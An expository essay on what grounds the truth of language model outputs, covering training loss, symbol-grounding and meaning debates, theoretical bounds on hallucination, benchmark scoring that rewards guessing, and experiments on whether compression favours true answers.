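# Computation and human writing as grounds for the truth of what language models say

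## What a language model does and what "grounded" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It generates text by repeatedly picking a next piece according to those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have one at their core. Engineers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, so its output resembles what people write. Much of that writing is true, but a good deal of it isn't. A model's output can therefore be *typical*, meaning probable given how people write in that context, without being correct. This raises the question of what makes output correct, and how much programs and machine-checked proofs can contribute to that.

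### Predicting the next token

The training text comes largely from the web. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2025) describes one collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which holds 156 billion tokens of English. (A token is a word, part of a word such as "-ing", or a punctuation mark.) Its makers filtered out duplicates, computer code and sentences containing words from a blocklist, but none of these filters tests whether a sentence is true.

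Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then compares this prediction with the token that actually came next. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe it, an update to the network's parameters makes the actual token more probable in that context and the other tokens less so. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual tokens:

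$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the sum. Lower probabilities add more. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 adds about 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 adds about 4.6. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to the token the writer put next. If a web page wrongly states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the loss at that position falls when the model gives "Sydney" more probability.

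To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above 0, the same question can get different answers on different runs, including contradictory ones.

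After training on text alone, a model is called a base model. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 handbook on the later stages of training, calls it "a predictor, not an assistant". Given a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers then train it further. They may reward answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as whether code runs or a final number matches the expected answer.

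Chess illustrates the change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that learned from games people had played on the website Lichess in 2022. After an intermediate round of training on worked examples, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. If half of all players make the same blunder in some position, that blunder is a good guess for a model predicting human games, but playing it in a puzzle would earn a reward of 0.

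In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that prompting a model is really asking it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Shanahan maintains that this remains true after further training on human feedback. The description is exactly right for a base model, but it seems strained for a model trained on the chess puzzles, because that model's probabilities no longer estimate what a person would play.

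### What makes a claim true, and why a model says it

A claim is true if it describes things as they are. Correspondence theorists, who hold that truth consists in a relation between a claim and the facts, can accept this as a summary of their theory. Deflationists, who hold that "it is true that snow is white" amounts to no more than "snow is white", can accept it too.

People who ask whether a model's output is "grounded" may be asking what makes the claim true, why the model produces it, or what entitles a reader to accept it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes part of this distinction by separating the string of words, the proposition they express, and the world, which determines whether the proposition is true.

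The claim that 2,147,483,647 is prime is true because no whole number except 1 and the number itself divides it. Its truth doesn't depend on what anyone has written. The number was already prime before Leonhard Euler reported a proof in a letter of 1772, and it would still be prime if every copy of the letter had been destroyed.

A model calls the number prime because people have often written that it is, and predicting their words lowers the model's loss. The number is $2^{31}-1$, so it comes up often, both as a Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two) and as the largest whole number that fits into a common 32-bit format used by programmers. If the same pages had all called it composite, the same training would very probably have produced a model that calls it composite.

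Adding two gives 2,147,483,649, which is not prime, since 3 divides it, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write that down. If a model outputs this claim, the claim can't come from thousands of copies of the sentence. Training may have given the model something like the schoolbook test for divisibility by 3, or the model may only be reproducing the pattern that long, unfamiliar numbers are usually composite. It might just as well call the number prime, because that sentence would look so much like the famous one about 2,147,483,647.

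So human writing explains why a model says that 2,147,483,647 is prime, but it doesn't make that claim or the one about 2,147,483,649 true. It can still give a reader a reason to accept a claim. People kept writing that 2,147,483,647 is prime because Euler had proved it, so a reader has a decent reason to trust the written record on this point. There is almost no written record about 2,147,483,649, so the reader needs some other ground, such as doing the division.

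Writing does make some claims true, namely claims about writing. Shanahan compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world. Frodo's return is a fact about a world that Tolkien made up, and that "little star" comes next is barely more than a fact about the wording of a rhyme. In all three cases, the bare model produces a likely continuation.

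Shanahan goes further and concludes that whatever mechanisms the model uses cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. This doesn't seem to follow, because the loss determines what training rewards but not how a network achieves it. If a network learned to apply the test for divisibility by 3 because that helped it predict arithmetic in textbooks, part of its machinery would be responding to a fact about numbers, whether or not we would say the network had "beliefs".

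### Whether the words mean anything

Human usage determines what the sentences about the two numbers mean, and the numbers' properties then determine whether those sentences are true. If English speakers had always used "prime" for numbers divisible by 3, "2,147,483,647 is prime" would be false and "2,147,483,649 is prime" would be true, though the numbers would be the same. But some philosophers and linguists doubt that a model's output makes claims at all, and most of the literature on "grounding" is about that doubt.

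In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which explains each string of unfamiliar shapes with more unfamiliar shapes. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists have done to decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning a *first* language this way would only ever get from one set of meaningless shapes to another. Harnad thought that computer programs of the time were in that position, because whatever meaning their symbols had was in the heads of the people reading them. He proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses, so that "horse" connects to a learned ability to pick out horses.

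In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, and he suspects that its surprising success comes from regularities in language that show up only at very large scale. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports his view that training on images would not help, because it merely swaps the Chinese-Chinese dictionary for a Chinese-image one, with the images as one more set of statistics.

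The best-known version of the worry for language models is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and gets very good at predicting the messages, though it can't see either island. One day it starts to answer in place of one of the correspondents. The paper argues that the octopus's replies have no connection to what the islanders are talking about, and that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

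Whether the octopus has learned what "coconut" means is a separate question from whether the word in its message refers to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, address only reference. Suppose ants crawling across sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. Now suppose a logic student, Luke, texts the same words, having read a single mistaken sentence about Peano and nothing else. Luke has said something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's, even though he couldn't tell the two apart. Luke, unlike the ants, is using a name with a history that runs from Peano through generations of writers to his phone. The name has the same kind of history in a model's training text, so a model's lack of experience with Peano doesn't prevent its word "Peano" from referring to him. Mandelkern and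 Linzen don't conclude that it does refer, because that depends on whether a model counts as a member of the linguistic community, which they leave undecided.

A model's sentences are often new, but Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that new sentences can share this inheritance. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the machine made it by accident. If a program swaps the names in sentences at random and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", that sentence is meaningful, and false, even if nobody had written it before, because its words and the grammar that combines them both come from meaningful originals. The same would apply to a model's sentence about 2,147,483,649. Lederman and Mahowald do see a problem with names that a model invents for things it has just made up, since those names have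 no earlier use to inherit from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière count five meanings of "grounded" in this debate: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They think the referential kind, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about, is the one that matters for meaning, and they argue that models trained on human feedback can have it without a body or a camera. Referential grounding would do little for a reader who wants correct answers, since Luke's text message has it and is wrong. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a system whose words refer may also have no means of catching a new mistake.

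In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny outright that the outputs mean anything. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models have no such intentions. To support the first premise, they imagine Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes that she means the cricket bat. They think most people will still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though everyone else understood it differently. They also argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is in question, so nothing inside it could do what Sita's intention does.

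Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give an example that supports the opposite view. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse who treats Jane has followed the instruction as given, so the words had a public meaning that the doctor did not intend. On this view, to be meaningful, an output needs only conventional words with the right causal history, used in a coherent conversation, and doesn't need a mind behind it. Stone and Stojnić can also account for the Sita case, because for them the word she uttered depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary produced the sound. They also describe how current models compute a different vector for an ambiguous word in each context. This undercuts the claim about "bat",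 because the single shared vector is only the starting point of the processing.

Stone and Stojnić seem to be right about this, and what follows takes model outputs to be true or false in the ordinary sense of their words. Little below depends on this, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people learn things from chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the output is that a bat is a mammal and can fly, the reader takes "bat" to be the animal, since only that reading answers the question. The reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. The reader still forms a true belief, though they leave open how this amounts to knowledge if the output isn't anyone's testimony. They describe some outputs as "true on their most natural interpretation", and anyone who shares their view can read "true"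 that way below.

Programs and proof checkers can test a claim without relying on what people have written about it. A program is a finite list of exact instructions, and its output depends on those instructions and the input, not on how often people have written the answer down. A formal language, such as the Lean language that some mathematicians use, has exact rules for what counts as a statement or a proof step. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof in such a language only if every step follows from the axioms by those rules. All of this is symbol manipulation in Harnad's sense, since the machine uses only the shapes of the symbols. Harnad saw that as a handicap in a theory of the mind, but it is useful in a checker because a famous theorem and a statement that nobody has ever written down are checked in the same way. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement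 means the same thing as the English sentence.

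## What follows if a model only matches human writing

A perfectly trained base model would give every piece of text the probability it has in human writing, so it would repeat people's mistakes about as often as people make them. Real models are trained on only a sample of that writing, so they also have to assign probabilities to statements that the sample doesn't settle.

### Typical, believed and calibrated

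Let $p(r \mid c)$ be the probability that the text $r$ follows the context $c$ in the kind of writing that the training text samples. This probability measures how typical $r$ is in that context. It is a product with one factor for each token:

$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

No factor exceeds 1, so a long sentence has a tiny probability even if it is ordinary. The useful comparison is between rival answers in the same context, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". A model has its own estimate of these probabilities, written $\hat p$, and its average loss over human writing is lowest when $\hat p$ equals $p$. If 70% of passages give one answer and 30% give another, a model at that optimum assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which is called frequency matching.

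How typical a statement is of human writing doesn't measure how many people believe it. Almost everyone believes that an elephant is heavier than a teacup, but hardly anyone has written it down. Many people have written about dragons guarding gold without believing in dragons. Newspapers report the day someone robbed a bank but not the thousands of days when nobody did.

A model that matches the frequencies of answers in human writing may still not be calibrated to the truth. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Calibration compares the forecaster's probabilities with the weather, whereas frequency matching compares a model's probabilities with what people wrote. Suppose that for each of 100 questions, 70% of written answers are right and the rest all make the same mistake. A frequency-matching model puts 0.7 on the right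 answer every time. If, for each of another 100 questions about popular misconceptions, 70% of written answers make the same mistake, the model puts 0.7 on the mistake every time. It matches the text perfectly in both batches, but the answers to which it gives 0.7 are all true in the first and all false in the second. Over a mix of the two kinds of question, its probabilities would be calibrated to the truth only if 70% of the questions were of the first kind.

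Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this. At temperature 0, the model would get every question in the first batch right and every question in the second wrong. Real networks may not match frequencies exactly, since a correct answer can be easier to predict than a mistaken one, but the loss itself doesn't require this.

### Falsehoods that models repeat because people do

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A common answer is that you get arthritis, but there is no good evidence for this. The best model they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family.

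The larger models did worse on these questions, as one would expect if they were imitating human text, because a larger network predicts that text better and the text is often wrong on these questions. When Lin, Hilton and Evans changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so size wasn't a handicap in general.

Lin, Hilton and Evans chose many of the questions after seeing GPT-3 fail on them, so the 58% doesn't measure how truthful GPT-3 was overall. They also counted "I have no comment" as truthful, which raised the scores of small models that gave uninformative answers. The models they tested are also old, and later rounds of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. But it is still true, as it was in 2021, that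 a better predictor will more reliably reproduce a falsehood that is typical of human writing.

### The argument that models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper than copied mistakes, and that even a model's true statements have something wrong with them. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text.
2. Predicting text is not aiming at truth.
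3. So the model is indifferent to whether its statements are true.
4. So when one of its statements is true, that is luck.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them, whereas a bullshitter may get the facts right. In a passage quoted in a Language Log post, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

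Because it's far from clear that a language model tries to deceive anyone, Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while "soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. In their abstract on the law and technology site LLRX, they write that models clearly meet at least one of these definitions, by which they mean the soft one. They also think "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" for a model's false statements, partly because it better predicts how models behave. Hallucination is a mistake in perception, and a model that makes up a reference hasn't perceived anything.

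The premise that models are trained only to match human writing is true of base models, but most models that people use are later trained on rewards, such as human approval. Approval is an imperfect stand-in for truth, but training a model to earn it differs from training it to predict the next token on a web page.

The training target doesn't settle how the trained network works. So although predicting text is not aiming at truth, it doesn't follow that the model is indifferent to truth. Shanahan's argument about truth has the same gap.

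Sarah Fisher replied to the charge that language models bullshit in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024). She says a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but she thinks suitable guardrails can prevent it. Whether a system bullshits then depends on how its makers built it, much as whether a human speaker bullshits depends on the person.

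Fisher seems right that the verdict should apply to the whole system, but not every guardrail would change the verdict. If a developer adds a second language model to reject answers that look odd, and that model also just matches human writing, the arthritis answer will pass. A guardrail that looks the answer up in a curated medical database could change the verdict.

Indifference to truth also doesn't seem to be a fault in itself. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth, and nobody calls its output bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that engineers designed the calculator to give correct sums but designed ChatGPT to produce text that looks right. That's a fair answer, but the charge then depends on what the system was built for and how reliable it is, and those can change from one model to the next.

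### Whether the true statements are true by luck

Here, a statement is true by luck if the same way of producing it could easily have produced a falsehood. A typesetter setting a table of logarithms in 1900 might not know or care what a logarithm is, and might aim only to copy the manuscript. His indifference doesn't make the printed values right by luck, because a mathematician computed them, and if the logarithm of 2 had been different, the manuscript would have been different too.

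The same holds for a model's output that 2,147,483,647 is prime. That output goes back to Euler's proof, and if the number had a divisor other than 1 and itself, people would very probably have found it and written that the number is not prime.

People were repeating the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis long before anyone had looked into it, and they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. When a popular belief of that kind turns out to be true, a model that copies it is right by luck, and so are most of the people it copied. A model can also be right by luck when its training text doesn't include the answer. If it has never come across a certain person's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the correct date.

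So even if a model is indifferent to truth, its true outputs aren't necessarily lucky. Whether they are lucky depends on whether people have written about the subject and whether their writing responds to the facts. When there is no writing on the subject, we can calculate fairly exactly how often a good predictor will be wrong.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. They divide all plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Under their assumption, $p(E) = 0$, where $p$ is the distribution of the training text. The model's error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, the probability that it generates a string in $E$.

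To find a lower limit for this rate, they consider the apparently easier job of sorting. Imagine a pile of strings, half of them drawn from the training distribution and half picked uniformly at random from the errors. Any language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to every string. The rule is to label a string valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and an error otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of the pile that gets the wrong label is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, with "iiv" for "is it valid". Their result is

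$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Let $A$ be the set of strings above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between the probability the model gives $A$ and the probability of $A$ in the text.

The inequality takes only a few lines to derive. A sorting mistake is either a valid string outside $A$ or an error inside $A$, and each kind of string makes up half the pile, so

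$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

Every error inside $A$ has a model probability above $1/|E|$. The second term is therefore at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$, the probability that the model generates one of those errors. As for the first term, the model puts the same total probability outside $A$ as the text does, give or take $\delta$. Some of that probability can go to valid strings, but there are at most $|V|$ of them with at most $1/|E|$ each, which makes $|V|/|E|$ at the very most. The rest goes to errors outside $A$. Adding up gives

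$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;\le\; \hat p(E \cap A) + \hat p(E \setminus A) + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta$$

and the first two terms on the right are all the errors the model can generate, which is $\text{err}$.

Birthdays show how tight the inequality is. Kalai and colleagues have a version for questions with prompts, in which $V$ and $E$ are the valid and wrong answers to one question. Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the rule labels every date an error. It mislabels all the true dates and none of the false ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. By the inequality, the error rate must be at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365,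 or 99.726%.

The argument requires $\delta$ to be small, but it doesn't depend on generating one word at a time or on any particular kind of network. In base models, $\delta$ should be small. If a model gave the strings in $A$ too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down a little would reduce the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should already have removed the excess. Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

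### How many birthdays a model gets wrong

Any real model can give some birthdays correctly. Einstein's is all over the web, while someone else's may occur once, in an obituary. To estimate how much is missing from a model's training text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. In a sample of butterflies, the fraction of specimens that are the only one of their species estimates the chance that the next butterfly you catch belongs to a species you haven't seen. The corresponding fraction for birthdays is the singleton rate, which is the number of people whose birthday occurs exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number $N$ of examples. If it is 20%, about 20% of the birthday questions that come up in that kind of writing will concern someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. A calibrated model that answers as often as people do will get nearly all of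 those wrong.

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version for "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that the training data give no way to work out. The newer theorem allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

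where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, here 364.

The correction terms can put the theorem's guaranteed minimum error rate well below the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20%, $\delta$ set to zero and a million birthday examples, the third term is about 0.118, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7%. With a hundred million examples, the minimum rises to 18%, and Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method comes close to it, with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. The popular summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, is therefore about right only for a very large text.

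The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with each correct answer picked at random and independently of the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but arithmetic doesn't, because whether 3 divides 2,147,483,649 follows from a rule that also covers numbers nobody has written about. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model gets such a question wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Kalai and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty is that the network receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters.

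The theorem also doesn't cover falsehoods that a model imitates, because it assumes a text that contains none. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect real error rates to be higher.

A model can also avoid the bound entirely by giving up calibration. One that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the text always gives a date, its $\delta$ is 1 and the inequality sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it would never produce a plausible falsehood. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also points out that models can abstain.

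### Why models still guess after further training

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when they could abstain because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. According to a notice from Georgia Tech, their article for *Nature* is titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

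Their remedy is to announce a confidence level $t$ with every question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, and answering with 80% confidence loses a full point on average. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, recommends this kind of scoring too, with errors below "I don't know".

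The mathematics here is trivial and surely right, but it shows only which answers get the best score. How closely developers' training follows those scores is inferred from how much benchmarks matter in the field.

Current figures fit the idea that guessing is largely a choice. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The leaderboard for the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. If calibration to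 human text forced every strong model to guess, the rates wouldn't differ this much.

The rate can also fall quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The increase to 59% in the next version may not mean much, because the firm had changed the questions in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in October that it had removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones.

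A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, is third on that list at 8%. By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall AA-Omniscience score when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The word "guessing" is also slightly loose, because the rate counts every wrong answer, including those from a model that has absorbed a popular misconception and assigns it a probability of 0.95, which isn't guessing in any ordinary sense.

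Artificial Analysis publishes a score of the kind Kalai and colleagues want, with a point for a correct answer, a point off for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored barely above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a harder set of questions. It answers 79% of them correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. Of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gets roughly 57% wrong instead of abstaining, a hallucination rate about as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers 5%, so a developer who wants a higher ranking still gains more from a correct answer than from having the model abstain when it would have been wrong.

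## Whether learning to predict text favours the true answer

A language model has far too few parameters to store all its training text word for word, so it has to find patterns. True statements may follow patterns more than false ones do. If so, a model trained on text that is wrong half the time might still favour the true answer.

### The argument from compression

If a thousand pupils multiply 37 by 48, those who get it right all write 1,776 because they followed the same procedure, while the others write 1,676, 1,786, 444 and so on. A network can learn the procedure once and use it to predict the correct answer to any multiplication, but it would have to memorise the wrong answers one by one. Much the same seems to hold outside arithmetic. Many timetables, weather reports and novels fit with Paris being in France. Someone who puts it in Spain contradicts them all, and the next person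 to make a mistake will probably put it somewhere else.

Information theory makes this idea more exact. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an event of probability $p$, so a model's loss, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits per token to which the model could compress the text. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. According to the principle of minimum description length, the best explanation $M$ of some data $D$ is the one that makes

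$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

as small as possible. Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down the data with its help.

Krestnikov (2026) starts from this principle in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. If a text contains both right and wrong answers, a full description has to cover the true rules, the source of the wrong answers, a record of which answers came from which source, and any details the rules don't determine. Scattered errors make this description long, because no rule generates them. A false rule that everybody applies consistently may take no more bits to describe than the true rule. On this argument, compression should lead a model to filter out scattered errors but not consistent ones.

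This argument has a gap, because a model can learn the true rules without giving true answers any extra probability. If half the answers in the training text are wrong, even a model that has worked out exactly how to multiply gets the lowest loss by matching how often each answer appears. A lean towards the truth would have to come from how networks learn in practice, and finding out whether there is one takes an experiment.

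### Training on problems solved both ways

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution simplifies $3(2x+5) - 4x$ to $2x + 15$, and a wrong one gives $2x + 11$. In one version of the training text, the errors are random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$.

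Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This test is biased. Suppose half the answers to a problem are correct and four equally common errors make up the rest. A frequency-matching model gives the correct answer 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct answer wins every comparison by four to one, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. To remove the bias, Krestnikov adds up all the errors:

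$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Here $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are its probabilities for the wrong ones. In the example, the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 4 \times 0.125) = 0.5$. In the experiment, the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, on average 12 per problem. Only one of them appears in the training text, and it appears as often as the correct solution. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text therefore scores exactly 0.5, however many wrong solutions are in the sum.

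The table gives averages over four training runs. Pair accuracy, the usual test, is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution beats the one wrong solution in the text.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
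| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model does favour the correct solution when the errors are random, but by only nine points over frequency matching. Pair accuracy is 37 points above chance, which makes the preference look four times as large. Giving the right side a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.5 on every problem would raise the loss by only about 0.02 bits per problem, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove the preference.

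The smaller models show no preference for the truth, but their low scores aren't evidence that they prefer error. When Krestnikov trained models on a related text with no false rule in it, the 86-million-parameter model put 99.7% of this probability on the correct solution and the 3.5-million-parameter model put only 64.1% there, because the smallest models put some probability on strings that never occurred. On a second set of texts, in which each problem comes with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and was 59.4% at 86 million, close to the main result.

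When the true rule competes with a single false rule, the models show no preference between them at any of these sizes. They favour the true solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When both solutions have the same length, the shares are between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the false rule is more common than the true one, the model favours the false rule. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong.

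Models also failed to favour the truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a false copy in which every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of the original and false paragraphs favoured the true version of new paragraphs 46% to 49% of the time.

Pair accuracy is a bad measure of preference, but the advantage it detects can still be useful. If 30% of people give the right answer and the other 70% are evenly divided among seven errors, a frequency-matching model at temperature 0 will give the right answer every time, because each error has only a 10% share. In Krestnikov's test of generated solutions, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained on a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. The splitting of errors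 may account for some of that gap. For someone who only wants the right answer, it doesn't much matter whether the gap comes from this splitting or from a preference for the truth.

### Two failed attempts to show that compression is the cause

If compression explained the lean, a model should favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes more bits to describe. An experiment in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, seemed to confirm this. The text used several false rules for each type of problem instead of one, with one chosen at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten.

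In the revised version, Krestnikov measured the share on the same models and withdrew the claim. The share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Adding false rules had only divided the probability of error into smaller parts.

The second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication and made it longer. The rule gives $a \times b$ plus an offset from a table with $L$ entries, chosen by the remainder when $a$ is divided by $L$, so the model has to learn one offset at $L = 1$ and 64 at $L = 64$. The 86-million model's share rises from 55.6% at $L = 1$ to 71.8% at $L = 64$ when measured against the one wrong solution in the text, as the compression argument predicts, but falls to 51.3% when measured against everything the rule could have produced. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many offsets, so the one in the text gets less.

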